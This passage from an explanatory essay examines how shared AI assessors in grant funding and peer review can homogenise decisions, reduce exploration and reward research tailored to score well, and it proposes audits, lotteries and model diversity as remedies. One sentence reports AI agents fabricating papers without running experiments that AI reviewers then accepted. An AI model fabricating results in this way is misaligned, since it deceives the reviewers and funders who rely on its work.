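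Some of that agreement is legitimate, because every employer should reject a CV that doesn't fit the job. Random choice is also a questionable baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what independent answers are assumed to look like, and on which models and questions are compared. For a funder, the best baseline is how often human panels make the same mistakes as one another. Existing studies don't measure this directly, but they give some cause for concern. When AI agents ranked laboratory experiments, they agreed more with one another than with measurements, and Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores.

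The four-funder example ignores budgets. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model a simple budget limit in which two employers, choosing in random order, can hire only one candidate each. Each employer can use its own independent ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, both employers will rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better candidates overall if both used their own rankings.

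In a small example, two funders can each support one of three proposals, worth 10, 5 and 0. Each has a panel that ranks the proposals correctly half the time and in random order otherwise. The funder that chooses first gets an average value of 7.5. The other picks its panel's favourite from the remaining two and gets 5.21, for a total of 12.71. If both funders instead use the same AI, which ranks correctly 53% of the time and randomly otherwise, the first gets 7.65, but the second has to take the next proposal on the same list, which is worth 5 on average. The total falls to 12.65. If only one funder went back to its panel, it would do slightly worse on average.

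The loss here is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the AI ranks correctly 55% of the time. A shared assessor can therefore make funders' combined choices worse even when it is more accurate, but the effect may well be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture (many decision-makers using one algorithm) poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

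Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It points out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Similarly, four funders with money for 100 projects between them will fund 100 whichever models they use, and when an independent funder rescues a good proposal, another loses its place. This is a strong reply to the claim that shared models shut out more applicants. It is weaker for journals that publish every paper they consider sound, because they have no fixed number of places. It also doesn't settle whether funders with a shared model would support the right projects.

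Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a shared assessor is that it may explore too little, a point critics had barely developed. Suppose an established method works in 40% of projects and a new one would work in 60%. Funders who share an assessor all back whichever method has the better record. If no more than one of the new method's first three projects succeeds, its record looks worse than 40% and the funders drop it. The chance of this is 35%. If four funders each relied on their own three projects, the chance that all four would drop the method at this stage would be 1.5%.

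In their simulations, separate assessors found the best options more reliably than a shared assessor of similar quality, even when places were limited. But a shared assessor that pooled all the separate assessors' information made better choices than those assessors and learned roughly as much. Pooling may be impractical for funders, because each would have to collect and share its experts' opinions, which would remove much of the reason for using AI.

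### Research designed to score well

Applicants also learn what scores well and adapt their work. Having an AI rewrite a paper can raise its AI review score without any new experiments. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting also made papers more alike. The average similarity between papers, measured on their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 means identical.

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu and colleagues model how authors and reviewers might adapt to each other. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signals that are easy to check, such as a familiar structure or an automated score. Both people and AI systems can use any of these strategies. In the main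 numerical example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and the other figures are as follows.

| Type of work | Cost to the author | Accepted after careful assessment | Accepted after proxy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.1 | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% |

If all reviewers are careful, exploratory work pays better, at 0.65 - 0.2 = 0.45 against 0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35. If all use proxies, acceptance-oriented work pays 0.55 and exploratory work 0.25. When a share *y* of reviews use proxies, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is

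α + β*y* = -0.1 + 0.4*y*.

The feedback parameter β measures how fast this advantage grows as proxy assessment spreads. The advantage becomes positive when *y* passes 25%, so authors begin to switch while most reviews are still careful.

Reviewers make a similar calculation. If a share *x* of authors do acceptance-oriented work, the advantage of proxy assessment is

γ + κ*x* = -0.2 + 0.4*x*.

The second feedback parameter, κ, is positive because acceptance-oriented work is assumed to add to reviewers' workload, so they save more time by cutting corners. Reviewers begin to switch to cutting corners when *x* passes 50%.

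The main result is that this community ends up in one of two stable states, apart from rare starting points on the boundary between them. In the first, careful reviewers assess exploratory work, and in the second, proxy reviewers assess acceptance-oriented work. Which state the community reaches depends on where it starts and how quickly each side adapts. Once there, nobody gains by changing alone. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so counting publications would not reveal a problem. But if an exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second.

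The lower value depends on the assumption that acceptance-oriented papers are worth 0.6. If they were worth 1.2, authors would behave the same way, but the proxy state would be the better one, at 0.78. Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. They also assume that authors and reviewers have only two options each and copy whichever is more successful, and the basic version of the model doesn't limit acceptances. If either β or κ were zero, authors and reviewers would no longer reinforce each other's behaviour.

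Some evidence suggests that β could be positive in practice. In one cited study, AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Making papers easier to produce could also favour acceptance-oriented authors, even if reviewing didn't change. If they wrote twice as many papers, they would earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 under careful assessment, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors.

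In the example, escaping the proxy state through audits alone would require careful outside assessment of more than 75% of submissions, which is most of the work that AI assessment was supposed to save. Paying reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2 for careful work would also be enough. The bonus could end once careful reviewing and exploratory work could sustain each other.

### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

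Conferences publish many of their reviews, including AI-written ones, and developers may train future models on them. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in a controlled experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from ICLR 2024. They then trained four successors on the 2024 reviews, with AI-written reviews making up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the training mix, and had them all review 2,000 other papers.

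The successor trained only on AI reviews used less of the rating scale. It gave a 3 in 11% of its reviews and a 6 in 40%, compared with 20% and 33% for the successor trained only on official reviews. Its repeated reviews of the same paper were about 11% more alike, and its reviews of different papers were about 5% less varied. Even the 33% mixture reduced the share of 3s to 9%.

Weak papers benefited most. Where an official reviewer had given a 3, the successor trained only on AI reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 68% of cases, compared with 55% for the one trained on official reviews. This suggests that training on AI reviews makes the successor worse at identifying weak work. The experiment did not test whether it also disadvantages good but unusual papers.

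Ho and colleagues also trained a further generation of models, some of which had predecessors trained on the 33% mixture. When these models were trained on more AI reviews, their repeated reviews of a paper were 3% to 8% more alike than those of models without that history. The difference largely disappeared when they were trained only on official reviews, so keeping human reviews in the training data may prevent much of the narrowing. Adjusting a model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with official reviews restored some variety between reviews of different papers, but made repeated reviews of the same paper even more alike.

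The experiment used one small model from 2024, one conference and two rounds of retraining, so it provides little evidence about how large commercial models will develop. The similarity measure may also partly reflect writing style. Agreement with official ratings fell only modestly, from 74.6% to 72.5%. Ho and colleagues do not think such a collapse is inevitable, or that more varied reviews are always better.

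### Signs that reviews and papers are becoming more alike

Baumann and colleagues found that ICLR 2026 reviews labelled as fully AI-generated were slightly more alike across different papers than the other reviews, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467. The gap was much larger when they had AI agents review 60 papers, with averages of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude. Stock phrases were part of the reason. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers.

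Two reviews can use similar language without finding the same problems. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) therefore used a language model to list the separate problems in each review and match the ones they shared. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, so reviews with five and eight problems that share one have an overlap of 20%. The average overlap between ICLR reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12, but was still well worth having.

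AI use probably explains some of the increase. In the 2026 and 2027 rounds, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. When Gusev had a model reword old human reviews, overlap rose by less than one point, so shared style explains only part of the gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of those may contain AI writing that the detector missed. Reviewers who use AI may also differ from those who don't, for example by spending less time on each paper, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the extra overlap.

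A randomised trial at ICML 2026, which Gusev cites, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Reviewers allowed limited use of language models wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer than reviewers banned from using them, but scores and decisions were almost unchanged. This suggests that help with reading and polishing has little effect on decisions, but it provides little evidence about systems that make the judgement themselves.

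Bao and colleagues looked for changes in research itself, using almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts reporting at least one null finding (no effect or no difference) had been rising in both fields, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine. The centre of each field also moved further from its 2010 position, and in medicine the range of topics widened and then shrank.

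AI assessment is not the only possible cause of these trends. Researchers also began using ChatGPT to choose questions, analyse data and write, and a model that rewrites an abstract could leave out a null result that the paper still reports. Medical research was also changing as the pandemic receded. In addition, most studies published in 2023 had been funded earlier, when hardly any funders used language models. A funder could measure the effect of AI assessment by using it in a random half of its calls and comparing the projects chosen in the two halves.

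Bao and colleagues also built a simulation in which AI lets scientists run more studies, but makes the studies' errors more alike and hides more null results. A simple formula shows why similar errors matter. If *n* studies each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is

ρ + (1 - ρ) / *n*.

The average of 100 independent studies has 0.01 times the variance of a single study. If the studies have a correlation of 0.1, this rises to 0.109, so the 100 studies are about as informative as nine independent ones. The best amount of AI use in the simulation was therefore partial, and it was lower in fields that already had many studies. Hiding null results reduced a measure of net knowledge from 0.76 to 0.47. The researchers built these harms into the simulation, so it shows only that they could outweigh the benefit of extra studies.

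### Human panels and more varied AI

Human panels also favour conventional work. Evaluators in Boudreau's experiment gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists deciding whether they would adopt an AI-written hypothesis gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty.

Panels turn away strong applicants too. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, found that funded applicants performed better on average than rejected ones, but that the best rejected applicants had a higher citation impact than the funded ones. This comparison is rather one-sided because it picks out the best of the rejected group. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) makes a fairer comparison between NIH applicants who narrowly missed a grant and those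 who narrowly won one. The near-misses went on to have more citations per paper and a larger share of highly cited papers. Part of the difference may have arisen because weaker near-misses left research.

Hidden false rejections are therefore not a new problem, but AI could make them worse. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select the proposals they rated as more novel, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was not, though the sample was small and the model is old. Baumann and colleagues argue more generally that human errors are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while a bias in a widely used model affects every decision in the same direction. But a shared bias may also be easier to find and correct. If 20 funders use a model that marks down qualitative research, one test could reveal the bias and one correction could help them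 all.

Better design can also make AI reviews more varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system whose agents search the literature slightly differently each time. The system scored 0.31 on a measure of review diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained specifically to write reviews.

A funder could also tell its AI assessor to favour uncertain ideas. Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance of success for one proposal, give or take 5 points, and 50% for another, give or take 25. Ranking them by the top of each range, 65% and 75%, puts the less certain proposal first. Hedden and Raghavan describe a study of one large company's hiring data in which such a rule selected a more demographically diverse group than ranking by estimated quality did. However, the rule needs a reliable measure of uncertainty, and the confidence a language model states is often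 unreliable.

### Finding out what an assessor misses

The most direct way to find false rejections is to fund a random sample of rejected proposals. In the example with 600 rejections, a funder could pick 30. If 270 of the 600 would have worked, about 13 or 14 of the 30 should succeed. If only 30 would have worked, one or two should. That difference is large enough to show which kind of assessor the funder has, although 30 projects are too few to give a precise error rate. Even if all 30 failed, up to about 10% of the rejected projects could still be workable.

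The 30 projects would use 7.5% of the funder's 400 grants. If they replaced typical funded projects, the funder would lose about 21 successes with the good assessor and about 9 with the poor one. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the funder would drop its lowest-ranked projects to make room. The funder would still have to wait years for the results. It should not tell the teams or the people who judge the outcomes which projects the AI had rejected.

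Old records cannot replace this test because they contain no results for rejected proposals. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which compares ways of screening job applicants, had the same problem, as a firm's records contained no interview results for people it had never interviewed. Sending a random sample of rejected proposals to full expert review would be cheaper and quicker, but it would show only where the experts disagree with the AI and would miss any error they share. A sample of 5% is enough to measure a large error rate, but it would probably not change how applicants write. In Liu's example, changing that required careful assessment of more than 75% of submissions.

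Partial lotteries reduce shared errors directly. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) proposes lotteries in which stronger claims get better odds. In its simulations, these lotteries substantially reduced the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected. Suppose the four funders that use one model all reject the same 30% of good proposals. If each funder instead gave those proposals a 20% chance in its own separate draw, all four would reject a given proposal 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the share of good proposals rejected everywhere would fall from 30% to about 12%. Funding these proposals would mean rejecting some that the model scored higher, so lotteries make most sense where scores are close or unreliable. Lotteries also let funders see how some low-scoring projects turn out.

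Buying models from four companies may not give a funder independent assessments, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes whoever built them. Funders could test for this by giving each candidate model the same set of old proposals with known results and counting how many good ones they all reject. A slightly less accurate model that recognises good proposals the others reject may be more useful than another copy of the best one. Human reviewers who have not seen the AI's score can also catch good proposals that the models miss.
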